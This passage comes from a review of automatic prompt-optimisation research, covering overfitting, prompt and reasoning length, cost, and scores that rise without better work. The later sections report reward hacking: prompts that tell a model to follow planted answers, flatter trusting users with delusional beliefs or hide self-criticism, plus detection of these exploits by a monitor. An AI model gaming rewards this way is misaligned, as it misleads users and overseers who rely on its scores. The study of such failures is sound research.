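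These results show that a large validation gain can reverse, but Giummarra and colleagues ran each search only once per setting, so we can't tell how often either optimiser overfits.

### Rules written from particular examples

The document that SkillOpt wrote for DeepSeek on MATH-500 mentions right triangles with sides 8, 15 and 17, and an identity about the distances from a point to opposite corners of a regular octahedron. Giummarra and colleagues traced both to specific training problems. The mathematics is correct, but few new problems need it, and the model reads it before every problem.

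*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) shows in a small experiment how far a prompt can fit the examples its proposer reads. The task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence law. Correct answers on the 64 test questions rose from 44 to 47 when the proposer could not see those questions, and from 44 to 61 when it received them as feedback. This was one run of an early version of their optimiser, so the sizes are rough, but most of the larger gain must have been specific to those questions. A user who gives DSPy no validation set creates a similar situation.

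In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud told the proposer not to reuse the scenario of any question it had seen, even with the names changed. They found eight-word sequences from the benchmarks in only three of 19 final prompts, and those sequences were all stock phrases, though this check can't detect paraphrases.

Overfitting of this kind can make a prompt very long. Zhu and colleagues tested their optimiser SAGE on FiNER, where the task model sorts items in financial text into many similar categories. They compared it with two simpler searches, a genetic algorithm and one that rewrote the best prompt from a summary of its errors. SAGE reached the highest accuracy on the 1,000 training examples, and its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as it added more rules for telling categories apart. The prompts from the other two searches levelled off near 3,000 tokens. On the test set, the rewriting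 search scored 77.5 per cent, SAGE 76.5 and the genetic algorithm 76.2.

Zhu and colleagues attribute SAGE's result to overfitting. The order of the scores fits that explanation, but one percentage point is only four or five of the 441 test questions, and SAGE still finished slightly ahead of the genetic algorithm. They also tested the prompt with the best validation score, which may not have been the longest. So the evidence that the extra text was useless is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, 9,000 extra tokens would cost $72 per 1,000 calls, or $1.80 if the provider had cached them.

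On AppWorld, where the model completes tasks in simulated phone apps, SAGE again had the highest training accuracy, but its prompts were the shortest, at about 1,500 tokens compared with 3,000 for the genetic algorithm. On the test set, the genetic algorithm scored 79.8, SAGE 79.2 and the simple rewriting search 78.0, so the highest and lowest scores differed by three tasks out of 168. A search can therefore fit its training examples closely without producing a long prompt.

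### Answers that change in both directions

Comparing accuracy before and after a search misses most of the changes a new prompt makes to individual answers. Mitra and Mahmud counted recoveries, where a wrong answer became right, and regressions, where a right answer became wrong. They call the sum of the two "churn", while the net change is recoveries minus regressions. In five of their nine combinations of benchmark and task model, churn was at least five times the net change.

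On the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, for example, the new prompt corrected eight answers and made nine correct ones wrong, so accuracy fell by only one question even though 17 of the 49 outcomes changed. Randomness in the model seems to explain little of this. On another benchmark, one of 42 outcomes differed between two runs of the same prompt, while an edited prompt changed ten.

Churn also determines how noisy a comparison is. If every answer scores 0 or 1, then

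σ² = churn/n − (net change/n)²

For the hearsay prompt, σ is 0.59, so with 25 validation questions the standard error is about 12 points. The best of three equally good prompts would gain about 10 points on average by luck. The actual search chose among three revisions, and the one it chose gained 12 points on validation but lost 2 on the test. Over all 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test, so about a third of the validation gain disappeared on the test.

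A rewrite that changes many answers needs a larger validation set than a small edit does. Adding ten rules at once is harder to judge than adding one.

### Why noise alone does not favour length

Luck in the final choice, like luck in GEPA's batch test, doesn't itself favour long prompts. If nine candidates and the original are equally good and their scores equally noisy, the search replaces the original 90 per cent of the time, but the replacement is longer than the original only as often as the candidates are. So the growth must still come from the proposer, which mostly adds text.

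One partial exception is that noise favours candidates that change more answers, because their scores vary more. For example, suppose two candidates are exactly as good as the original, but one changes 5 per cent of the answers and the other changes 35 per cent. If errors are independent, the one that changes more has about a 44 per cent chance of scoring highest, compared with about 31 per cent for the other and 25 per cent for the original. This would favour longer prompts only if they tended to change more answers. But deleting half of a prompt may also change many answers, while adding a rule about a rare case changes hardly any.

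Candidates in a real search can be nearly equal. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 12 searches for prompts that detect toxic comments in several languages. When the researchers picked the best prompt in each pool on half of the test questions and scored it on the other half, it showed no advantage over the prompt the search had returned. They could rule out a loss of more than 1.1 points from using the returned prompt. Each pool had seemed to hold a prompt 2.1 points better when the same questions were used for both picking and scoring. In a pool like that, much of the ranking is luck, and the winner's length depends mostly on the lengths of the candidates.

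In other pools, some candidate prompts really are better than others. On the lying puzzles, Melcer and colleagues found that choosing among five revisions by validation score in each round gave higher accuracy than always keeping the latest revision. Testing a single revision against the current prompt gave no significant improvement. Extra candidates therefore raise both the chance of finding a better prompt and the chance of choosing one that only fits the sample.

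### Prompt length in theories of generalisation

A longer prompt has more room to store details of the sample. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, turn this into a bound. Take a prompt of at most L tokens, a vocabulary of T tokens and N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its success rate on the sample differs from its success rate on the whole task by no more than

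[√(8L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ))] / √N

The bound is very loose because it holds for every such prompt at once, including strings of gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, you would need about 9.3 million examples to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the gap for a 1,000-token prompt is below 10 points.

They also prove that no bound this general can do much better. For some specially constructed model and task, almost any sample of 100 examples has a 44-token prompt that scores at least 95 points higher on the sample than on the whole task. They conclude that for a result to carry over for every possible model and task, the number of examples must grow in proportion to prompt length. Real models and readable instructions are much less extreme, so the proof isn't a reason to reject a 1,500-token prompt whose user has only 300 examples.

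Other theorists get tighter bounds by giving some prompts more weight than others. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) compares a bound that weights all prompts of a given length equally with a tighter one of this kind. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) takes the weights from a language model that has already read a prompt optimised on some of the data. In its simplest form, if P(p) is the weight of prompt p, set before anyone looks at the N examples, the gap is at most

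√[(ln(1/P(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

Suppose the language model gives each token a probability of one in eight. With 3,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 13 points for 50 tokens of text and 59 points for 1,000. Predictable text raises the limit less, so general advice that any model might have written carries less risk than an equally long list of oddities from the training set. This fits the contrast between the formatting rules and the octahedron, though a loose upper limit can't show that a particular rule will fail.

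These bounds matter most for examples the proposer has read. The proposer doesn't see the validation questions, so the lucky gain on them depends on how many prompts the search compares and how many answers those prompts change. Nine prompts of 12,000 tokens have the same expected lucky gain as nine of 12 tokens if σ is the same.

### What a larger validation set would fix

More validation questions make the winning score less inflated. Hu and Tang tested this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. With 16 selection questions, the final score overstated accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. In their tests of existing optimisers with 16 validation questions, the score overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

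A larger set can also lead to better choices. Let e be the standard error of each candidate's score and s now the spread of the candidates' true accuracies. If the errors are independent, the share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

s² / (s² + e²)

With a true spread of 2 points and a σ of 0.3, that share is 10 per cent with 25 questions, 31 per cent with 100 and 64 per cent with 400. However, better selection can't help much when few rewrites are good, and in Hu and Tang's detailed runs only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instructions. Larger selection sets led to larger real gains on a question-classification task but not on grade-school maths.

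Scoring the same tasks repeatedly is easier than adding new ones, but it only averages out randomness in the model or the judge and doesn't make the sample more representative. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that chose its winner on 24 tasks with a judge whose scores varied. Its authors expect a larger set or repeated scoring to shrink the gap between validation and test results, though they tried neither.

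A larger set screens out harmful edits. An edit that changes 10 per cent of the answers and lowers accuracy by 2 points has about a 17 per cent chance of looking better on 100 questions, and less than a 0.1 per cent chance on 2,500. But a larger set is no better than a larger GEPA batch at removing harmless padding, which still looks like an improvement almost half the time.

Validating a prompt on one model also can't show whether it will suit another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the text that Pandey and colleagues' search had added, and it answered about one more question correctly on each test with a hand-written prompt than with the optimised one.

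Even if the search measured accuracy perfectly, it would not penalize length, so it would still return a 12,000-token prompt instead of a 3,000-token one for the smallest real gain in accuracy.

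## How a search for accuracy changes the length of reasoning

A prompt also affects how much the task model writes. Written reasoning often raises accuracy, and the score doesn't penalize the extra length, so a search that happens to try a prompt asking for reasoning will tend to keep that prompt.

Searches can find such prompts without a hint. In an experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), GEPA chose the opening words of a model's response instead of its instructions. Both task models were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The proposer was told which maths answers were right and had no limit on length. Both searches found explicit instructions to reason, nine tokens long for Olmo-3-7B and 64 for Qwen3-14B. The experiment had only one run per model, but the nine-token opening shows that a request for reasoning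 can be very short.

Asking for reasoning may account for much of an optimiser's gain. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a plain request to think step by step achieved most of the gain from structured prompts and added 164 tokens to the prompt. MIPROv2's prompts, which included worked examples, added 1,816 on average. The paper calls the plain request the most cost-effective method, but it counts only prompt tokens and leaves out those generated during reasoning.

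### Accuracy and length across 31 prompts

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) measured how accuracy varies with reasoning length. They gave several models the same maths questions with 31 instructions, including word limits, bullet points and a request to answer in Chinese. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on 500 problems from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

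| Instruction | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 10 | 42% |
| Only use bullet points | 185 | 75% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

Almost all of the 31 prompts fell close to a single curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The style of the reasoning mattered much less than its length.

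Each additional correct answer costs far more on the second part of the curve than on the first. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, going from 10 to 189 tokens per question would cost $7.16 more per 1,000 questions and bring 370 more correct answers, or about 2 cents each. Going from 189 to 586 would cost another $15.88 and bring 20 more, or 79 cents each. A user who values a correct answer at 50 cents would be better off stopping at 189 tokens. Ranking prompts by accuracy alone puts the prompt that produces 586 tokens first, regardless of how much a user values a correct answer.

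The search may fail to distinguish the last two prompts. Suppose exactly one of them gives the right answer on 10 per cent of questions, and the longer prompt's true accuracy is 2 percentage points higher. On 100 validation questions, the longer prompt would score higher about 68 per cent of the time and the shorter one about 21 per cent, with ties making up the rest. So on the flat part of the curve, a search for accuracy tends to select prompts that produce longer answers, but sometimes selects ones that produce shorter answers. On the steep part, it would almost always select the more accurate prompt.

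Lee and colleagues explain the curve with a threshold for each question, which they call its token complexity. They predict that the model answers correctly when its response is at least as long as the threshold, and incorrectly otherwise. This rule matched the outcomes about 90 to 97 per cent of the time. The match is partly guaranteed, because they chose each threshold to fit the same 31 outcomes, and a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong fits perfectly.

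Longer reasoning can lower accuracy, so the rule doesn't always hold. Llama 3.3 70B scored 77 per cent with "be concise", using 443 tokens, and 74 per cent with "think step by step", using 552. An accuracy-only search would pick the shorter prompt there. If the rule held exactly, adding reasoning would never lower the score, and nothing in the score would stop a search from adding more.

Using a single prompt for every question also wastes tokens. GPT-4o answered 42 per cent of the problems correctly with hardly any text, but a prompt that elicits reasoning does so on those problems too. Lee and colleagues estimate from the thresholds that if the model used only the minimum number of tokens needed for each problem, it would reach its best accuracy with an average of 121 tokens instead of 586. No prompt is likely to achieve this, because the model would have to know in advance how hard each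 problem was.

Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, found similar excess length by editing reasoning after Llama-3.1-8B had written it. They removed repetitive or irrelevant steps, merged wordy ones and had the model answer again from what was left. The text shrank by 31 to 53 per cent with little loss of accuracy on maths, common-sense and science questions. However, the model had already written the long version, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have reached the same answers by writing only the short one.

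### Models that reason before they reply

Unlike many current models, GPT-4o and the others in those 31-prompt tests don't reason at length unless prompted to. The difference was already large in early 2025 models. *CoThink* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared four models of the same size on five competition maths problems that all four solved. The ordinary model used 770 tokens on average, while the three reasoning models used 3,610, 4,774 and 6,067, partly because they kept rechecking correct answers.

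*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy with output length in newer models on 200 maths, coding and science questions. With its reasoning effort set to medium, GPT-5.5 scored 86 per cent with 4,692 tokens. At the highest setting it scored 90 per cent with 13,271 tokens. This raised the cost of the whole run from $28.20 to $79.60, or about $6.43 more for each of the eight extra correct answers. Within one model, then, accuracy still seems to rise with length and then flatten, though at much greater lengths.

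The relation between reasoning length and accuracy differs from model to model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 83,585 tokens to score 82.5 per cent, while GPT-5.4 scored 82.0 per cent with 3,177. Claude Opus 4.7 scored within 1.5 points of Opus 4.6 with about a quarter of the tokens. Du and colleagues picked questions on which models differ widely in the number of tokens they use, so the gaps on ordinary work are probably smaller. They also varied the model and the effort setting, not the prompt. A search that can change only the prompt may have much less influence over a model that has learned when to stop reasoning.

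Even within one model, a good instruction can raise accuracy without making the output longer. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, used small models whose built-in reasoning can be switched on or off. They had a stronger model study cases where reasoning changed the answer and condense the lessons into about 56 tokens of advice. With reasoning off and the advice in the prompt, the models wrote less than they did with a modest reasoning budget and no advice, and they were more accurate in five of six comparisons.

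In the same experiments, the value of built-in reasoning depended heavily on the model. Full reasoning beat the advice by an average of 16.8 points for the two Qwen models and 1.3 points for the two Gemma models. Dropping full reasoning saved 77 per cent of output tokens for Qwen and 36 per cent for Gemma. A search that could switch reasoning on or off and scored only accuracy would usually choose full reasoning for both, though the case for it is much weaker with Gemma.

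### Reasoning where the prompt demanded only JSON

Han and Kim (2026) provide the clearest measurement of a search lengthening answers, although length was not the subject of their experiment. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, they studied what happens to the other requirements in a prompt when a search scores only whether answers are correct. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and tests before the main runs.

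On HotpotQA, the starting prompt told the model to return only a single JSON object (JSON is a format programs use to exchange data). The object had to contain an answer of at most 20 words and the titles of the paragraphs that supported it. If the paragraphs didn't contain the answer, the model had to write "UNANSWERABLE".

Han and Kim ran three searches with each of GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, using 100 training and 150 validation questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the proposer. The score was exact match, the share of answers that agree with the reference answer. The scoring code accepted the first JSON object anywhere in the response. Han and Kim then used fixed code to check every requirement on 450 test questions, including 150 from which they had removed the supporting paragraphs. They cut off all responses at 200 tokens in both the searches and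 the test.

All three optimisers broke requirements that the score ignored, by the criterion set in advance. The share of responses with invalid citations rose by 22 percentage points for GEPA, 42 for MIPROv2 and 11 for TextGrad. The model wrote "UNANSWERABLE" on 89 per cent of the unanswerable questions with the starting prompt, but on only 22 per cent with MIPROv2's prompts. It looked as though searching for accuracy had made the model less likely to meet other requirements.

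Three other findings didn't fit that interpretation. Nearly all the requirements were still in the prompts, with a key phrase surviving in 61 of 63 cases. On SQuAD 2.0, a simpler reading test with the same kind of prompt, the model became slightly better at declining unanswerable questions. On HotpotQA, violations of unrelated requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause.

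Han and Kim separated the responses that contained a JSON object from those that didn't. Their rules counted a response without one as violating every requirement about its content, and such responses made up 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. Each response without a JSON object was exactly 200 tokens long and consisted of reasoning about the question, because the model had reached the token limit before it got to the answer.

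They then reran the starting prompt and the nine optimised prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The table shows averages over the three searches with each optimiser.

| | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token limit | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Cut off before any answer, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Exact match, 1,024-token limit | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
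| Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024-token limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |
| 90th percentile of output length, in tokens | 85 | 303 | 355 | 235 |

With the higher limit, all 4,500 responses contained a readable answer. Citations were slightly better than under the starting prompt, and the model declined unanswerable questions about as often as before. Accuracy rose further for every optimiser, and MIPROv2 went from last place to first. So the searches had found prompts that led the model to reason before answering, despite an instruction against it that was still in the prompt, and under the lower limit this reasoning had used up the space for the answer. The searches hadn't weakened compliance with the requirements in general.

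The harm depends on the program that reads the output. A program that accepts only JSON would reject any response that starts with reasoning, while one that extracts the JSON object from the surrounding text would accept it. The starting prompt wasn't safe with a strict program either, because the model usually put formatting marks around the object. Those marks are easy to strip automatically, though, and the reasoning also adds several hundred tokens to the bill.

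Reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain in accuracy. With the higher limit, TextGrad's prompts raised exact match by 35.6 points, but only 25.7 per cent of responses began with reasoning. Reasoning could account for the whole gain only if nearly every one of those responses was to an answerable question and turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the gain likely came from shorter answers that match the reference wording, since exact match counts a correct answer in a longer phrase as wrong. On SQuAD, exact match rose from 0.350 to between 0.720 and 0.780, and no response ran out of space.

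The study used one task model, and each search tried at most ten prompts. Han and Kim also chose the test with the higher limit after seeing the first results, and didn't test those differences for statistical significance. But the share of responses without an answer fell from as much as 47 per cent to zero, which is too large a change to be chance.

### Searches that ended with shorter answers

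In Giummarra and colleagues' two-model comparison of GEPA and SkillOpt, the search for better maths prompts shortened output instead of lengthening it. GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 points, while average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. The median fell from 515 to 263, so the reduction wasn't limited to a few very long responses. These counts include the model's internal reasoning as well as its visible reply.

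The prompt told the model to reason internally and reply with only the boxed final answer. DeepSeek already reasons before it replies, so an explanation in the reply mostly repeats that reasoning. Removing the explanation saved tokens while keeping the reasoning that helps accuracy.

Giummarra and colleagues checked every answer that changed. Eighteen went from wrong to right, and in 12 of those the original response had reached the 4,096-token limit before giving an answer. The other six original answers were mathematically correct, but the scoring code rejected their format, such as 106 instead of 106°. Four answers went from right to wrong, three of them because the new response was missing or cut off. The researchers found no case where the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. With a higher limit, some of the 12 original responses might have reached the right answer, which would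 have made the gain from shorter replies smaller.

In that search, correct answers counted for 65 per cent of the score, a readable format for 20 per cent and a completed call for 15 per cent. A response that ran out of space lost the marks for correctness and format, so the scoring strongly favoured prompts that led to finished answers.

With Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA's prompt also raised accuracy, but total tokens per response rose by 63 per cent, from 1,382 to 2,253. The increase came entirely from the prompt, which raised input from about 163 tokens to 1,414, while output fell from about 1,219 to 839. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the longer prompt would be cheaper to use, at about $45 per 1,000 questions instead of $50. The prompt saves money when an output token costs more than about 3.3 times as much as an input token. The ratio is lower for some open models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, for which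 Faisal and colleagues quote $0.17 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the optimised prompt would cost about 35 per cent more.

Asking a model for a short reply doesn't necessarily shorten its reasoning. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to give only the short answer, work quickly and not overthink. Average output still rose from 111 tokens to about 156, with no gain in accuracy. The prompt also contained long instructions about which words to copy and how to link facts across paragraphs, and the model may have used the extra tokens to work through them.

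Shah, Badhe and colleagues (2026) argue in *CROP* that existing optimisers lengthen reasoning because they score only accuracy, but their own measurements mostly suggest the opposite. The table compares the instruction "think step by step" with the prompts TextGrad found when it scored only accuracy. LogiQA consists of questions from logic exams.

| Model and task | "Think step by step" | TextGrad's prompt |
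|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM8K | 198 tokens, 95.3% | 186 tokens, 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, counting objects | 101 tokens, 96.0% | 25 tokens, 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LogiQA | 541 tokens, 65.2% | 663 tokens, 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 123 tokens, 90.2% | 101 tokens, 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, counting objects | 56 tokens, 92.1% | 33 tokens, 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LogiQA | 287 tokens, 61.2% | 212 tokens, 60.1% |

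TextGrad's prompts led to shorter answers in five of the six cases. Accuracy was also lower in four of those five, and the one case with longer answers had the largest gain in accuracy. These results fit the idea that longer reasoning helps, but they also show that a search can fail to find prompts that produce it. On the counting task with Gemini, a standard four-word instruction scored 5.5 points higher than the prompt the search found.

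The prompts themselves partly explain this. The GSM8K prompt includes instructions to think step by step but to be "extremely concise", and the counting prompt includes a request for a concise response "to ensure proper parsing". The proposer seems to have included these instructions to keep extra text from interfering with the scoring code. The LogiQA prompt, in contrast, sets out a procedure for analysing each question. However, these searches started from short prompts that mainly fixed the format of the answer, not from "think step by step", and Shah and colleagues don't report how long the answers were under those starting prompts. So the searches may still have made the answers longer than they were at the start.

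Longer prompts don't always come with longer answers. Faisal and colleagues found that GEPA added about 701 tokens to the prompt on their programming tasks, compared with 56 for their own method. With built-in reasoning switched off, the model produced fewer output tokens with GEPA's prompts than with theirs, and average accuracy was almost the same.

### When answers get longer and when they get shorter

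Whether a search lengthens answers depends first on how much reasoning the starting prompt already produces. If a model answers immediately on a task that needs several steps, asking it to reason can raise its score by many points. If it already reasons, asking helps less, and shorter replies may score higher if the scoring code can parse them more easily. A score close to 100 per cent also leaves little room for improvement, which may be why answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems hardly changed when Büssing and colleagues removed the penalty on output tokens from their search.

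A limit on output length can push in either direction, and a simple model shows why. Let a₀ be the accuracy of a prompt that draws short answers, all of which finish. Let a₁ be the accuracy of a longer-winded prompt on the responses that finish, and q the share that the limit cuts off. Since a response without an answer scores zero, the search prefers the longer-winded prompt if

(1 − q) · a₁ > a₀

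On HotpotQA, Han and Kim's starting prompt had an accuracy of only 19.3 per cent. Even if the limit cut off 47 per cent of the longer responses, reasoning would raise accuracy as long as more than 36.4 per cent of the rest were correct. On a task where short answers are right 85 per cent of the time, if the limit cut off 10 per cent of the longer responses, more than 94 per cent of the rest would have to be correct for reasoning to help. The same kind of limit can therefore lead the search to long answers on one task and short ones on another.

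Suppose the shop's task model doesn't reason by itself and labels 80 per cent of messages correctly, and writing a sentence of explanation before the one-word label raises this to 84 per cent. A search for accuracy will keep the instruction to write that sentence. If the shop later switches to a model that reasons before replying, the sentence may no longer improve accuracy. Even then, in a new search that starts from the old prompt, GEPA would reject a revision that only removes the instruction, because the revision would tie with the old prompt rather than beat it. The answers get shorter only if brevity raises the score, for example by preventing cut-off responses or formatting errors.

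## Prompts that raise the score without doing the task better

Suppose the shop's staff add the code [R] to the end of a message once they have paid a refund, and nobody removes the codes before the search. The proposer may notice them and write, "If the message ends in [R], label it refund." The score rises because the validation messages have the codes too. New messages don't have codes yet, so the rule never applies to them.

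This rule and a useless voucher policy can both survive the search, because it selects text only by score. If someone deletes the voucher policy, the score stays the same and the bill falls. Deleting the rule about codes lowers the score, although new mail gets the same labels as before. A clean-up that cuts text only when the score holds steady would therefore remove the padding and keep the exploit. The exploit is only nine words long, so even a short prompt can have a badly inflated score.

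### Instructions stricter than the task

Singhal and colleagues found a milder kind of gaming when they used TextGrad and PrefPO to rewrite requests whose conditions a program can check. TextGrad changed one request's minimum of 50 sentences to "exactly 65" and banned words that another request allowed. The researchers call it prompt hacking when a prompt restricts the output more than the criteria require to make a pass more likely.

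Such a restriction can be sensible because language models often miscount. If a request asks for at least 50 sentences, a model that aims for exactly 50 may stop at 48. Aiming for 65 leaves room for error and still satisfies the request. But a story that would have ended well after 55 sentences now has to continue for another ten, and the checking program can't detect the damage. Singhal and colleagues argue that these restrictions make responses worse in ways the score doesn't measure. That is plausible, but they measured pass rates and rated the prompts, and did not assess the quality of the responses.

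TextGrad's 4,002-character prompt shows how padding and needless restrictions can overlap. The task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop and end it with a set question. The prompt bans apostrophes, quotation marks, contractions and possessives throughout the poem, and asks the model to check the character code of the final question mark. Much shorter versions passed just as often, so most of these rules did not raise the score, but they did make natural dialogue harder to write.

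### What the 12.8 per cent baseline changes

To see how common this was, Singhal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each prompt with its criteria and flag the prompts that added restrictions. GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times, and they used the majority verdict.

| Prompts | Share flagged | Average length, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 |
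| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 2.2 |
| Original requests | 12.8% | 1 |

No optimiser had changed the original requests, so the flags on them can't be evidence of optimisation. One of these requests asked for start-up ideas for developing regions and added "Make sure the response is in English", a requirement the criteria didn't mention.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 12.8 per cent of clean prompts and never misses a real case. If r is the true share of hacked prompts, the judge will flag a share of

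F = r + 0.128 · (1 − r)

Solving for r gives 84 per cent for TextGrad, 28 per cent for PrefPO and 21 per cent for PrefPO-Minimal. The correction lowers every figure but raises the ratio of TextGrad's figure to PrefPO's from 2.3 to 3.

However, long prompts probably attract more false alarms than short ones, because the judge had instructions to check every line and fail a prompt for a single excess restriction. Suppose that every stretch of text as long as the original request has an independent 12.8 per cent chance of being flagged. A prompt 14.7 times as long would then have an 87 per cent chance, one 4.7 times as long 47 per cent, and one 2.2 times as long 26 per cent. The observed rates were 86, 37 and 31 per cent, so length alone could produce much of the pattern. This model is crude, because the lengths are averages over whole pools of prompts and vary widely. Still, it remains unclear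 whether TextGrad's lines are more restrictive than PrefPO's or there are simply more of them.

The judge's standard was also strict. In one worked example from its instructions, a prompt fails because it forbids a required closing phrase anywhere except the last line, a rule that would do little harm to an essay. The three verdicts on a prompt were unanimous in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, but a judge can be consistently wrong, and nobody compared its verdicts with a person's. Singhal and colleagues advise readers to trust the differences between methods more than the absolute rates, but even the differences need some caution because of the effect of length. The examples are stronger evidence that the behaviour exists than the percentages are of how often it occurs.

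### Copying a judge's vocabulary

A prompt that requires 65 sentences still produces something the user asked for, but the prompt that copied a judge's vocabulary, mentioned earlier, did not improve the work by the available measure. Wahi first reported this case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an account of systems that revise their own prompts. The production system identified defects and explained its findings, and a judge model scored the explanations. Revising the prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision, the share of reported defects that are real, did not change.

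Precision doesn't measure how many of the defects present the system found. But Wahi attributes the rise to the revision's changes in wording. A search can exploit the judge's weakness without identifying it, by keeping the versions that score best, and a few borrowed terms may be enough to put one version ahead.

In the same report, an exploit raised the pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases to 100 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent without it, a difference of 15 cases. In another incident, corrupted labels led the search to delete correct compliance rules, so a faulty score can also lead to a worse prompt through deletions. Wahi notes that these observations came from production work, not a controlled comparison. They show that such failures happen but don't measure how often they occur.

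Wahi describes one check, a test case whose official answer is deliberately wrong. Ordinary reasoning shouldn't produce that answer, so a system that passes may have gained access to the answer key. The check wouldn't catch copied vocabulary. Catching that requires a second measure, such as precision, that doesn't depend on the same judge.

### Prompts that state the exploit in plain words

Biddulph and Carroll studied exploits directly by building three tasks with flawed rewards and running GEPA on them. For each task, they also defined a true reward that measured what they wanted, which the search did not use.

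The first task used multiple-choice questions. Half of them contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, for example in checking code. The reward on those questions went to the hinted answer, but the true reward always went to the correct answer.

In the second task, a user asked about a delusional idea, such as hidden cameras in the streetlights. Notes on past conversations showed whether the user trusted AI blindly or checked its advice. The model earned reward for agreeing with trusting users, but with sceptical users it earned reward for sensible behaviour, such as giving a realistic explanation and suggesting that the user talk to a person. The true reward applied these sensible criteria to everyone.

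The third task was to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason each link might be invalid. A language model graded the chain after reading this self-criticism, so listing flaws honestly could lower the reward. The true reward averaged two scores, one for the chain with all commentary removed and one for genuine self-criticism.

The table shows the highest-scoring prompt for two tasks and for one version of the multiple-choice task. The last column counts only cases where the exploit was possible.

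| Task | Reward used in the search | True reward | Responses that used the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer planted in checking code | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Replies to users with delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The problem with each of these prompts is visible in its text. The multiple-choice prompt tells the model to follow the code "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". The second prompt divides users into believers and sceptics and gives a separate strategy for each. The word-chain prompt includes the line "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

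Biddulph and Carroll also trained the task model on the same rewards with reinforcement learning, which changes its weights instead of its prompt. When models used an exploit often, a GPT-5 monitor detected it more reliably from GEPA's prompts than from the trained models' reasoning. A prompt usually has to describe a behaviour to bring it about, whereas a trained model can agree with a trusting user without writing down why. This advantage may not extend to complicated exploits, which a model would have to reason about in writing anyway.

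In three of the four versions of the experiment, the researchers told the proposer to write whatever strategies maximised the reward, even exploits, because the proposers had seemed reluctant to suggest them. All the prompts in the table came from runs with this instruction. Without it, the multiple-choice results were almost the same, probably because the planted answers were easy to spot, but in each of the other two tasks only one run in nine reached an exploit rate above 60 per cent.

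The study is therefore good evidence of what an exploit looks like in a prompt, but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary search would find one. The request may also have made the exploits easier to read. In the one word-chain run that found the exploit without the request, the monitor recognised it in 32 per cent of the cases where the model used it, compared with 93 per cent for runs with the request. The figure for the trained models' reasoning was 1 per cent.

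### What happens when someone deletes the exploit

After the search, Biddulph and Carroll described the exploit to Gemini 3 Pro and had it remove every instruction that would encourage it and keep the rest. The reward used in the search fell and the true reward rose. On word chains, the average true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49, and the share of responses containing the exploit fell from 47 to 25 per cent.

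Two rewards that move in opposite directions distinguish an exploit from other text, as the next table shows.

| Deleted text | Score | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Stays about the same | Stays the same or improves |
| A useful rule | Falls | Falls |
| An exploit | Falls | Stays the same or improves |

A team that sees only the score can't tell a useful rule from an exploit. The experiments that shortened prompts after a search, by deleting text that didn't affect the score, had the same limitation. They kept any text that raised the flawed reward, including the exploits.

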